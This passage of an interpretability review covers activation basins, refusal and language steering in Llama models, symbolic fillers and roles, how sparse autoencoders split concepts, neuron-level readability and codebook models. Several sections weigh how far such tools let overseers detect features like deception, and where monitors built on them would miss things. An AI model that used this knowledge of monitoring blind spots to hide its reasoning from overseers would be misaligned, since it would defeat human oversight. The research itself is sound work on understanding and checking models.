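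In some of their tests, Finlayson and colleagues also removed the preceding text, leaving only a marker for the beginning of the sequence. This isolates the feedforward layers, but in normal use attention keeps adding information from earlier tokens, which could keep an activation in its basin or move it out. They got similar results when they repeated the length measurements with the context restored, which suggests that removing it did not distort those measurements but does not show the same for the other tests.

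### Refusal, compliance and languages

Some basins correspond to a named concept. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. They mapped how much the layers stretched the space around each token of the model's responses. When the model explained why the sky is blue, its activations lay in a basin on the compliant side, and many tokens also had a shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, its activations lay in the refusal basin, and there was often a shallow basin on the compliant side.

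They then asked about the sky again and moved only the activations for the first token of the response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its activations for later tokens mostly stayed in the basin without further steering. Ordinary next-token prediction may be enough to continue a response that opens like a refusal, so this result doesn't require a lasting internal switch.

The effect looks discrete along this direction. The model could still represent harm in degrees, because several degrees of harm could lead into the same basin, or the model could represent the degree in other dimensions. The published maps illustrate the pattern with two questions, so they don't show what happens with borderline requests. Whether refusal has only one direction is a separate question.

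Finlayson and colleagues ran a larger test with languages, since the script of an output token usually shows which language the model is writing. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles lay in three separate basins, and the English basin covered the widest range of angles. They steered English activations toward Chinese by adding the difference between the average Chinese and English activations, multiplied by a strength. They chose the strength for each token that put its activation at the point of lowest speed in the neighboring basin, whereas researchers usually use one fixed strength for every token.

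| How the strength was chosen | Non-Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese tokens, other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without tuning | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Lowest speed in the neighboring basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

On web text from outside Wikipedia, the basin method produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than steering with a tuned fixed strength, a drop of 1.6 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the reduction was only about 6%. The basins contain useful information about how far to steer, but the best possible strengths did considerably better. A comparison with a method that also adjusts the strength for each token but ignores basins would show how much of the gain comes from the basins.

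### Symbols inside activations

Plateaus and basins are evidence about the effects of activations. There is also evidence that, for some tasks, the set of representations is itself discrete. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested whether activations computed from a finite list of symbols could replace a model's own.

Adding word vectors gives the same sum for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the sum doesn't show who chases whom. McCoy and colleagues therefore describe a sentence with *fillers*, such as "cats", and *roles*, such as subject. To combine a filler with its role, they multiply every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. Suppose cats is (1, 2), dogs is (3, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). Cats as subject gives (1, 0, 2, 0) and dogs as object gives (0, 3, 0, 1),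 for a total of (1, 3, 2, 1). With the animals swapped, the total is (3, 1, 1, 2).

In general, the computed activation is

*W*(Σ **f***ᵢ* ⊗ **r***ᵢ*) + **b**

where **f***ᵢ* and **r***ᵢ* are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and *W* and **b** stretch, rotate and shift the result. The method, called DISCOVER, learns all these values so that the computed activations come as close as possible to the real ones. The researchers then put the computed activations into the model in place of its own and check whether it still gives the right answer.

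They did this for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, replacing the activations for every part of the input that varied, at every layer. With the best set of roles, the largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The method doesn't work with every choice of roles. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, roles based on each letter's position from the left gave a poor approximation, while roles based on its position from both ends reproduced at least 99.98% of the outputs.

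DISCOVER also allows specific edits. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the code for 3 in its position and added the code for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. They also left certain combinations of filler and role out when fitting DISCOVER, then tested it on those combinations. For GPT-OSS, DISCOVER did substantially better than a strong guessing baseline on every task except arithmetic. This suggests that GPT-OSS usually combines fillers and roles systematically instead of giving each pair an unrelated code.

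McCoy and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its final period. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from real activations and 96% from DISCOVER's approximations, even though it was trained only on real activations. The real activations seem to scatter around the positions that DISCOVER's formula gives, and McCoy and colleagues describe the models as "approximately but not exactly symbolic". They did not test whether later layers pull activations toward these positions, as the basin account predicts.

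The finding is limited to tasks that people already describe with symbols, and the researchers supplied the roles. They also treated every filler as fully present or absent, though the same mathematics allows graded mixtures. A finite set of fillers could still be arranged smoothly. DISCOVER gives each whole number from −9 to 9 its own vector and doesn't restrict where that vector lies, so all 19 could lie on a smooth curve.

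### How steps and smooth changes can coexist

The tests that gave stepwise results differ from experiments in which moving along a curve of weekdays, ages or temperatures changed the output smoothly. Researchers interpolated different things, at different layers, and with different amounts of context, which may explain the apparent conflict.

Most plateau tests interpolate between unrelated activations, and the points in between correspond to no natural text. The smooth tests follow a curve fitted to neighboring values of one concept, so they stay close to activations the model produces. Later layers could push an activation that leaves the curve back toward it and still preserve differences along the curve.

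The layer at which researchers intervene also affects how sharp a transition looks. Janiak and colleagues intervened after the first layer, so nearly the whole network remained to sharpen a step. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened near the end, which seems to be largely why their weekday transitions looked smooth. The temperature experiment is better evidence for a smooth effect because the intervention was at layer 19, with about a dozen layers left that could have created a step.

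Wurgaft and colleagues kept the question in place during steering, while Finlayson and colleagues removed the context in some of their tests. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the average output over 16 prompts, which can hide sudden changes. If the output for each prompt switched abruptly from Monday to Tuesday, but at a different point along the path, the average would still change gradually.

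These results are all consistent with separate regions that contain graded coordinates. Suppose that *s* represents which region an activation is in, such as text about weather or text about cooking, and *c* represents the temperature within that region. Each layer changes *s* by the formula used earlier, 3*s*² − 2*s*³, and leaves *c* alone. An activation that starts at *s* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.4 has *s* = 0.03 five layers later, so it is almost entirely in one region, but its temperature is still 0.4. A plateau test that varied *s* would show a step, while a steering test that varied *c* would show a smooth change.

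Weekdays show that the graded part is optional, since their seven clusters leave no intermediate days for the model to preserve.

Representations of numbers seem to be partly continuous and partly discrete. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, averaged the activations for numbers from 4 to 20 in six models and compared two formulas for the distances between them. In the first, the distance between *x* and *y* is |log *x* − log *y*|, so it grows smoothly. The second adds 1 to this distance when one number has one digit and the other has two. The second formula fitted better at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its best rank correlation with the real distances was 0.940, compared with 0.921 for the smooth formula.

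The number line is therefore graded but stretched between 9 and 10. The stretch between 99 and 100 was much larger, and Cacioli found no comparable stretch between cold and hot temperatures. This suggests that the stretching comes from how numbers are written, not from a category such as "large". Llama's tokenizer treats both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so a change in the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. Larger distances between activations also don't guarantee an abrupt change in their effects.

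### Response speed along one concept

The combined picture predicts how fast the output should change along a single concept's curve. Let *m*(*c*) be the activation at value *c* on the curve, and let *F* be the result of passing it through later layers. For a small step *δ*, the response speed is

speed = ‖*F*(*m*(*c* + *δ*)) − *F*(*m*(*c*))‖ / ‖*m*(*c* + *δ*) − *m*(*c*)‖

This is the quantity from the circular probes, measured along the concept's own curve. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a related tool, the *pullback metric*, which uses the output's derivatives to calculate how much a small move in activation space changes behavior.

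The speed should stay roughly constant along the curve if the concept has a graded effect, but if each value has its own region, it should be low near the known values and peak between them. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are about 51 degrees apart. If, for example, 90% of the change from Monday to Tuesday happened in the middle 10 degrees, the average speed there would be about 37 times the average over the rest of the interval.

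Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances between activations closely match distances between outputs, but this doesn't settle this question. They compared only the days themselves, and seven equal jumps from day to day would produce as close a match as a smooth circle. A better test would start at an early layer where the concept is already present, keep the context, and measure each prompt separately before averaging. It would also compare moves along the curve with equally long moves off it.

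Temperature is a good candidate because ordinary text can mention 40.5 degrees as well as 40 and 41. A steady speed along the curve, with barriers between the curve and unrelated activations, would support the combined picture. Peaks in speed between neighboring degrees would mean the apparent curve is a chain of small regions. For numbers, a peak between 9 and 10 with steady speeds on either side would show that the stretch in the layout also appears in the activations' effects.

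Researchers could run the same test on requests that range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. A single peak in speed would show where the model switches from complying to refusing. Near-zero speed on both sides of the peak would mean that the later layers did not respond to finer degrees of harm, even if a probe could still detect them. A steady speed on either side would mean that those layers still responded to these finer differences.

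## Whether sparse autoencoders find a finite list of concepts

Researchers can measure how a model responds along a concept's curve only if they already know which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders instead produce a list of atoms without anyone naming a concept first. Many of these atoms have clear meanings. But when a concept lies on a curve, the autoencoder divides it among overlapping atoms, and where the divisions fall depends partly on the autoencoder's settings.

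### The strong feature hypothesis

The *strong feature hypothesis* holds that a model's representations consist entirely of a finite list of meaningful features. It combines four premises:

1. Everything the model represents has its own direction in activation space.
2. Each activation is the sum of the active directions, multiplied by their strengths, with nothing important left over.
3. Each direction has one meaning, which a person can understand without knowing the rest of the network.
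4. The list of directions is finite, and a large enough dictionary would contain all of it.

If all four held, an overseer could go through the list and check whether the model had a feature for, say, deceiving its users. Few researchers would defend all four together, but any plan to certify a model by checking every feature depends on them all.

Weekdays and character counts are counterexamples to the premise that every concept has its own direction. Models represent weekdays on a circle and character counts on a helix, and both shapes take up several dimensions. One reply is to count a whole circle as one feature. This keeps the list of features finite, but researchers should then be looking for shapes, and each atom of a sparse autoencoder is a single direction.

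A model may also have what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called *tacit* knowledge, which isn't represented anywhere in it. Suppose a chess program picks a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of continuations. The program represents positions and scores, but not the reason the move is good. A language model probably doesn't contain a literal search like this, and any decision it makes has to appear in its activations before it can affect the output. Unrepresented goals are a more serious worry. A bacterium behaves as if it wanted as many descendants as possible, but it has no representation of that goal, only many separate mechanisms that tend to serve it. If a model pursued a goal in this way, its list of features might not include the goal.

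The premise that an activation is a sum of concept directions can fail even if every concept has a direction. Suppose linear probes can read "small", "furry" and "mouse" from an activation. If the model represents a mouse as something small and furry with a few other properties, adding a mouse direction to the directions for those properties would count the same information twice. Later layers might use all three directions, but the activation isn't the sum of all three.

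Whether a direction has one meaning depends on what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. Even so, an atom that responds only to dogs clearly has a more unified meaning than a neuron that responds to dogs, tax forms and Korean. But some directions may only have a role inside the computation. For example, a program that repeats a step five times keeps a counter that matches nothing in its input or output. A model could have a direction for such a counter, and someone who looked only at the passages where that direction was active would struggle to name it.

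A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily get closer to the model's own list of concepts. Suppose a model represents colored shapes with three directions for color and three for shape. A dictionary with nine atoms could give "red square" and every other combination its own atom, so it would need one active atom per colored shape instead of two. In the extreme, a dictionary could have one atom for every activation in its training data, which would make the list complete but explain nothing about how the model represents concepts.

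Real dictionaries also miss some of a model's features, which is one reason the model predicts worse when it runs on their reconstructions. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a dictionary could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and raise the prediction error only slightly. So although an atom for deception is some evidence that a model represents deception, the lack of one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

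### How a dictionary divides a curve

Bhalla and colleagues studied how a sparse autoencoder represents a manifold. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from the manifold of each active concept. If every manifold is a ray, this model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

Suppose temperature lies on a quarter of a circle, at the point (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), with *θ* going from 0° for the coldest weather to 90° for the hottest. A dictionary could represent it in several ways:

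- *Capture* means that a few atoms span the whole shape. The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths cos *θ* and sin *θ*, reproduce every temperature exactly.
- *Shattering* means that each atom covers one piece. Atoms at 15°, 45° and 75° could cover 30° each. Only one is active at a time, and the average squared error is 0.023.
- *Dilution* means that many redundant atoms overlap. There might be ten atoms along the arc with four or five active at any point, and no small group that covers the whole arc.

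Shattering and dilution are both forms of *tiling*. Capture needs two active atoms here and shattering needs one, so an autoencoder with a tight enough limit on active atoms has to break up the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized encoder captures a shape spanning *k* dimensions if the reconstruction error is low, some *k* atoms span the same dimensions, and every pair of atoms in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2*k* − 1). For the quarter circle, *k* is 2, so the limit is 1/3. The shattering atoms are 30° apart and have a similarity of 0.87, so the theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary that contains them.

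To see what training does in practice, they first built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds were six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from a few manifolds, plus noise. They trained autoencoders with 512 atoms on these activations and varied how many atoms could be active at once. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active atoms. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more, redundant atoms diluted them.

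Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of about 33,000 or 66,000 atoms. They kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept's manifold, they added atoms one by one, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The results showed dilution, because the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. The published curve averages over concepts and autoencoders, so some combinations may come closer to capture.

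Individual atoms can still be easy to name. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one temperature atom labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another for extreme heat, which are active at opposite ends of the curve. Both labels are accurate, but an overseer would not learn from them that the model also represents the temperatures in between, or that it has them in order.

For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some atoms for the last digit and others for the decade. The year 1987 would activate an atom for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. Ten digit atoms and 20 decade atoms could identify every year from 1800 to 1999, which would take 200 atoms if each year had its own. An atom doesn't have to cover a single stretch of a curve, since the atom for 7 is active for 1977 and 1987 but not for the years between them.

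### Putting the pieces back together

Because a curve is spread over many atoms, researchers have to work out which atoms belong together. The atoms' directions are a poor guide. Two atoms that capture a plane may be at right angles to each other, and atoms for distant parts of a curve may have little in common. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which atoms are active on the same tokens. They set *sᵢ* = 1 if atom *i* is active on a token and −1 if it isn't, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets:

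*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* + Σ *hᵢsᵢ*)

The first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number *hᵢ* accounts for how often atom *i* is active overall, and the coupling *Jᵢⱼ* measures the direct link between atoms *i* and *j*. If there are only two atoms and both *h* values are zero, the atoms are in the same state with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*J*)), which is 88% for *J* = 1 and 12% for *J* = −1.

Captured manifolds produce positive couplings, because the same atoms are always active together. Shattered manifolds produce strongly negative couplings, because an activation that lies on one piece of the curve doesn't lie on the others. Dilution produces a mixture of the two. The method treats strong couplings of either sign as links, so it can group "cold" with "hot" because they exclude each other.

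Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring links between atoms, using nine atoms, three each for colors, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one atom is active when the other is, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed. This test was small, but the method also worked on a full Llama dictionary, where it recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how much measurement error and imprecision there is in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround, because atoms that respond to several concepts make the statistics less clear.

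### Splitting and unstable dictionaries

In *feature splitting*, one atom in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific atoms in a larger one. If a concept has a fixed number of separate parts, splitting should stop once each part has its own atom. If the concept lies on a curve, splitting has no natural stopping point, because each doubling of the number of atoms that each cover a small piece of it still cuts the squared error to about a quarter, as it did for the arcs of a circle. Researchers could tell clusters from curves by training dictionaries of several sizes and checking whether the number of atoms for a concept levels off.

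Several recent studies cited in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) report that dictionaries can also differ from one training run to the next. Bhalla and colleagues propose tiling as an explanation, which would account for some of the variation. Arcs can start anywhere on a full circle and cover it equally well, so two runs could divide the same circle differently. Costa and Tolooshams also cite theoretical work with other explanations, in which several dictionaries fit the data equally well or training gets stuck on a poor one. If tiling is the cause, atoms from different runs should regroup into the same curves even when the individual atoms don't match.

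The design of the autoencoder also affects which atoms it learns. Costa and Tolooshams define the *effective interference* between two atoms as

*I* = *ρ* × *π* × *M*

where *ρ* is the cosine similarity of the atoms, *π* is how often they are active together, and *M* is the average product of their strengths when they are. Neighboring pieces of a shattered curve can have a *ρ* of 0.87 and no interference at all, because they are never active together. In autoencoders trained on the small model Pythia-160M, tighter constraints on the design mainly reduced the overlap among atoms that were active at the same time. An atom's direction therefore depends partly on the company it keeps and on how the researchers built the autoencoder.

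### What it costs to give each atom one meaning

The nine-atom dictionary for colored shapes looks more efficient only if we count active atoms. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed in 2024 to score dictionaries by *description length*, the number of bits it takes to communicate an activation. Naming one of nine atoms takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. Naming one of three colors and one of three shapes takes 2 × log₂ 3 bits, which is the same, so the nine atoms have no advantage. If we also count the bits needed to transmit the dictionary, the six-atom dictionary takes fewer. At a realistic scale, naming 50 active atoms out of 65,536 takes about 586 bits, not counting their strengths, and doubling the size of the dictionary adds about 50 more. By this measure, splitting an atom is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds.

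Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, keep this picture of a sender and a receiver but use a simpler cost. Their rate *R* is the average number of active atoms, whereas the rate in *R*(*D*) was a number of bits. Distortion *D* is again the average squared error. They add a measure of polysemanticity:

*P* = the average, over all atoms, of 1 − (highest squared cosine similarity with any true concept direction)

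An atom that points exactly along one concept contributes 0, and an atom halfway between two concepts at right angles contributes 0.5.

A limit on *P* can never improve the best achievable combination of rate and distortion, because it only rules dictionaries out. To calculate how much it costs, Mencattini and colleagues assume that the true concepts are at right angles, that each is either off or on with strength 1, and that atoms are plain sums of concepts. For any dictionary in which every atom stands for one concept, it follows that

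*D* + *R* = expected number of active concepts

This is because each active concept adds 1 to the rate if it has an atom and 1 to the squared error if it doesn't.

For example, suppose 40% of a set of police reports involve both violence and weapons, 5% involve only violence, 5% only weapons, and the rest neither. The average report has 2 × 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.9 active concepts.

| Dictionary | Rate *R* | Distortion *D* | Polysemanticity *P* |
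|---|---|---|---|
| One atom for violence, one for weapons | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| One atom for violence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| One joint atom, active when both are present | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The joint atom, plus one atom for each concept when it occurs alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |

If each atom must stand for one concept, reducing the error to 0.10 or less takes 0.90 active atoms, more than twice as many as with the joint atom.

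The dictionary in the last row is the most worrying for oversight. It reconstructs everything perfectly, with fewer active atoms than the dictionary in the first row. But its atom for violence is active only when there are no weapons, so a monitor using this atom would miss 40 of every 45 violent reports. The sparsity gain from mixing concepts depends on how often they occur together. If only 1% of reports involved both and 44% involved each one alone, the last dictionary would save an average of 0.01 active atoms per report.

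Mencattini and colleagues found the same tradeoff in autoencoders trained on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions. *P* can't be calculated for a language model because nobody knows the true concepts, so they worked out how any good substitute should behave and checked whether existing measures behaved that way on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used measure clearly passed. One resource-intensive measure, in which a language model judges how interpretable the atoms are, did worse than far simpler ones.

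These calculations depend on each concept being a separate direction. On the temperature arc only one concept is active, but *D* + *R* is 2 for the pair of atoms that captures the arc and about 1.02 for the three that shatter it. *P* also depends on which directions we count as true concepts. If they are "cold" at 0° and "hot" at 90°, *P* is 0 for the pair and 0.21 for the three atoms. If they are "cool", "mild" and "warm" at 15°, 45° and 75°, *P* is 0.07 for the pair and 0 for the three atoms. So "monosemantic" has no definite meaning for a concept on a curve until someone decides how to divide the curve.

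### Using the network's own neurons

Some researchers now propose using the model's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary. The feedforward part of each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each one computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The list of neurons is finite and stays the same from one analysis to the next. Researchers had mostly given up on this approach because so many neurons looked polysemantic.

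*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the atoms of sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went much further and argued that the field had misread its main evidence for polysemantic neurons. One famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

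According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs started with one and acquired related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later also detected "diy" and then "do it yourself". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B split each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing, and the dogs and breeds example raises the same problem of what to count as one.

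Cammarata also trained an image classifier at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but within the network itself. Every version has a finite list of neurons, but the lists differ, so they reflect each network's size as well as how the world divides into kinds.

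Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire then ran more systematic tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. That test is fairly easy, since knowing the rough topic may be enough. In a harder test, the judge predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token, and using its predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

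Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel, though the two subjects are unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still do different jobs in different texts without doing both at once, so this figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

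In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

### Objections to the neuron list

Cammarata's essay had a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* lists three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. All three were responding to the essay before the November experiments came out.

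In a later response, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, researchers posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The researchers also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens, though they haven't yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used. These results mean that an overseer would have more neurons to read per token in a larger model, but they don't show that individual neurons are hard to read.

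Older evidence also counts against using neurons to explain networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explained AlexNet, an early image classifier, more completely and understandably than neurons did. Cammarata blames the messiness of another early classifier on its architecture, so the AlexNet result may not carry over to modern models.

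Even perfectly readable neurons wouldn't be enough to show how the residual stream works. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition and polysemantic neurons are different things. Features at right angles to one another involve no superposition, but if they don't line up with the neurons, each neuron will respond to several of them. Superposition may also occur without polysemantic neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not among the neurons. The curves for character counts and temperatures are in the residual stream.

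Readable neurons can also produce those curves. Suppose one neuron adds the vector (1, 0) with a strength that falls as the temperature rises, and another adds (0, 1) with a strength that rises. A person would correctly label them "cold" and "hot". Together they can trace the quarter circle, and a cool day differs from a mild one only in the ratio of the two strengths. A real model might use dozens of neurons, each active over its own range of temperatures. Even if every label were right, an overseer reading them one at a time could miss the curve, as with the atoms for cold weather and extreme heat. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

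## Training networks to use discrete codes

Atoms and neurons both vary in strength, so a few of them together can trace a curve that their labels don't reveal. Some researchers avoid this problem by training networks to use *codes*, fixed vectors that are each either present in an activation or absent. The inventory of codes is a finite list by design. This training tests whether a network can work with discrete codes.

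### Vector quantization step by step

Vector quantization replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a finite list called a codebook. By the 1980s, engineers were using it to compress signals. The usual way to train a neural network that uses it comes from VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that Aaron van den Oord, Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu introduced in 2017.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the codebook has four codes:

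- A: (2, 0)
- B: (0, 2)
- C: (−2, 0)
- D: (0, −2)

For a piece of text, the network computes the activation *h* = (1.5, 1). Its squared distances to the four codes are 1.25, 3.25, 13.25 and 11.25. Code A is the nearest, so later layers receive its value, (2, 0), instead of *h*. Specifying one of the four codes takes 2 bits.

Discrete codes make training harder because networks learn through small changes that reduce their error. A small change to *h* leaves A as the nearest code, so the error stays the same and the earlier layers get no signal about how to improve. The *straight-through gradient* works around this by calculating how the error would change if the code itself moved, then adjusting *h* as if it were the code. If raising the second number of (2, 0) would reduce the error, the earlier layers learn to raise the second number of *h*. This has no effect on the output until that number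 passes 1.5, when B becomes the nearest code and later layers receive (0, 2). The method is only a rough guide, since switching from A to B also lowers the first number by 2, which might increase the error.

Two further terms keep codes and activations close together:

‖sg(*h*) − *c*‖² + *β*‖*h* − sg(*c*)‖²

Here *c* is the chosen code, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the bracketed value as fixed. The first term, the *codebook loss*, moves the code toward the activation. The second, the *commitment loss*, moves the activation toward the code, and *β* sets how strongly. With *β* = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, one step moves A from (2, 0) to (1.9, 0.2) and the activation from (1.5, 1) to (1.51, 0.98).

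A code that is never the nearest to any activation gets no updates from either term, so it stays where it is and remains unused. If no text produced activations near D, for example, the codebook would effectively have three codes. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting the codes at the centers of clusters of real activations. They can also add a little random noise to each activation before choosing its code, so that the network sometimes uses a neighboring code instead.

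### Codebook Features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, inserted codebooks throughout existing language models and fine-tuned the models to work with them. They put codebooks at the output of every attention head, after each layer's feedforward part, or in both places. The codebooks quantize what each layer adds to the residual stream, but the stream itself stays unquantized. With codebooks in both places, the stream holds the token's initial vector plus a growing sum of codes.

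Their codebooks typically have 10,000 codes and work slightly differently from the four-code example. Each one picks the *k* codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activation and outputs their unweighted sum. Each attention head in the largest model outputs 64 numbers, which take up 1,024 bits at 16 bits per number, while a choice of 8 codes from 10,000 carries only 91 bits.

The models kept a surprising amount of their ability despite this tight bottleneck. The table shows how often they predicted the next token correctly.

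| Model | Codebooks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 21 million parameters | None | 59.3% |
| | Attention heads, 8 active codes | 57.9% |
| Wikipedia, 410 million parameters | None | 50.5% |
| | Attention heads, 8 active codes | 46.7% |
| | Attention heads, 64 active codes | 48.4% |
| | Feedforward parts, 100 active codes | 42.5% |
| Wikipedia, 160 million parameters | None | 46.8% |

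With 8 active codes per head, the larger model did about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. It also generated text at half its original speed or less.

Fine-tuning the model itself was essential. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the Wikipedia model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell to 31%. So the original model's activations did not already consist of a few codes from a list, or at least not codes this method could find. The codes describe the fine-tuned network, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand the original.

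The most informative test used an artificial task with known concepts, built on a *finite-state machine*. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. The one in this test had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and could move from each state to any of ten others with equal probability. A four-layer transformer read sequences of states digit by digit and learned to continue them. It had to represent the 100 states and another 686 combinations of a state with the first digit of the next one. Its activations had only 128 numbers, so it needed superposition.

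The original transformer made valid moves 96.8% of the time. With codebooks on the attention heads and one active code in each, the figure was 96.4%. Adding codebooks with one active code to the feedforward parts cut it to 63.7%, and bringing it back to 95.8% took 128 active codes per codebook. Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the version that scored 63.7%, so their clearest results come from a model that performed much worse than the original.

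In that model, many codes stood for single states, such as one that was active on the 0 in state 40. When a state code was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same rate of detection. The codes also controlled the output. Replacing the feedforward codes for one state with those for another shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the other state's. Replacing codes in only one feedforward layer, or only in the attention heads, had much less effect.

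Most of the 10,000 codes in each codebook went unused. The first feedforward codebook used 11, and the attention head that used the most codes used 3,071, but models that started with smaller codebooks did worse. In later layers, several states often shared a code, and those states tended to have similar predictions for the next token. The codebooks grouped activations by their effect on the output, so they used fewer codes than there were states.

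Tamkin and colleagues steered the language models by switching codes on. They looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage, and kept a code if the other passages that activated it shared a topic. In the Wikipedia model, 7.5% of generated texts mentioned football. The share rose to 47.5% when a football code filled one of the eight code slots in each head that had a football code, and to 95% when it filled all eight. Activating dragon codes in the story model raised the share of stories with dragons from 2.5% to 65%, and the dragon often appeared only many words later, where it fit the story. This kind of steering is simpler than adding a vector because there is no strength to choose. The scoring was crude. They used a keyword search to judge whether a text was on topic, and the only keyword for video games was "game", so a text about a football game would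 have counted as being about video games.

Codes that are either on or off have to represent degrees in some other way. A network could use different codes for mild and strong sentiment, or activate more codes as sentiment gets stronger. Tamkin and colleagues mention both options and also worry that codes may not express degrees well. The first option is a form of tiling, so a continuous concept would still be divided among many units.

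### Sparse autoencoders without strengths

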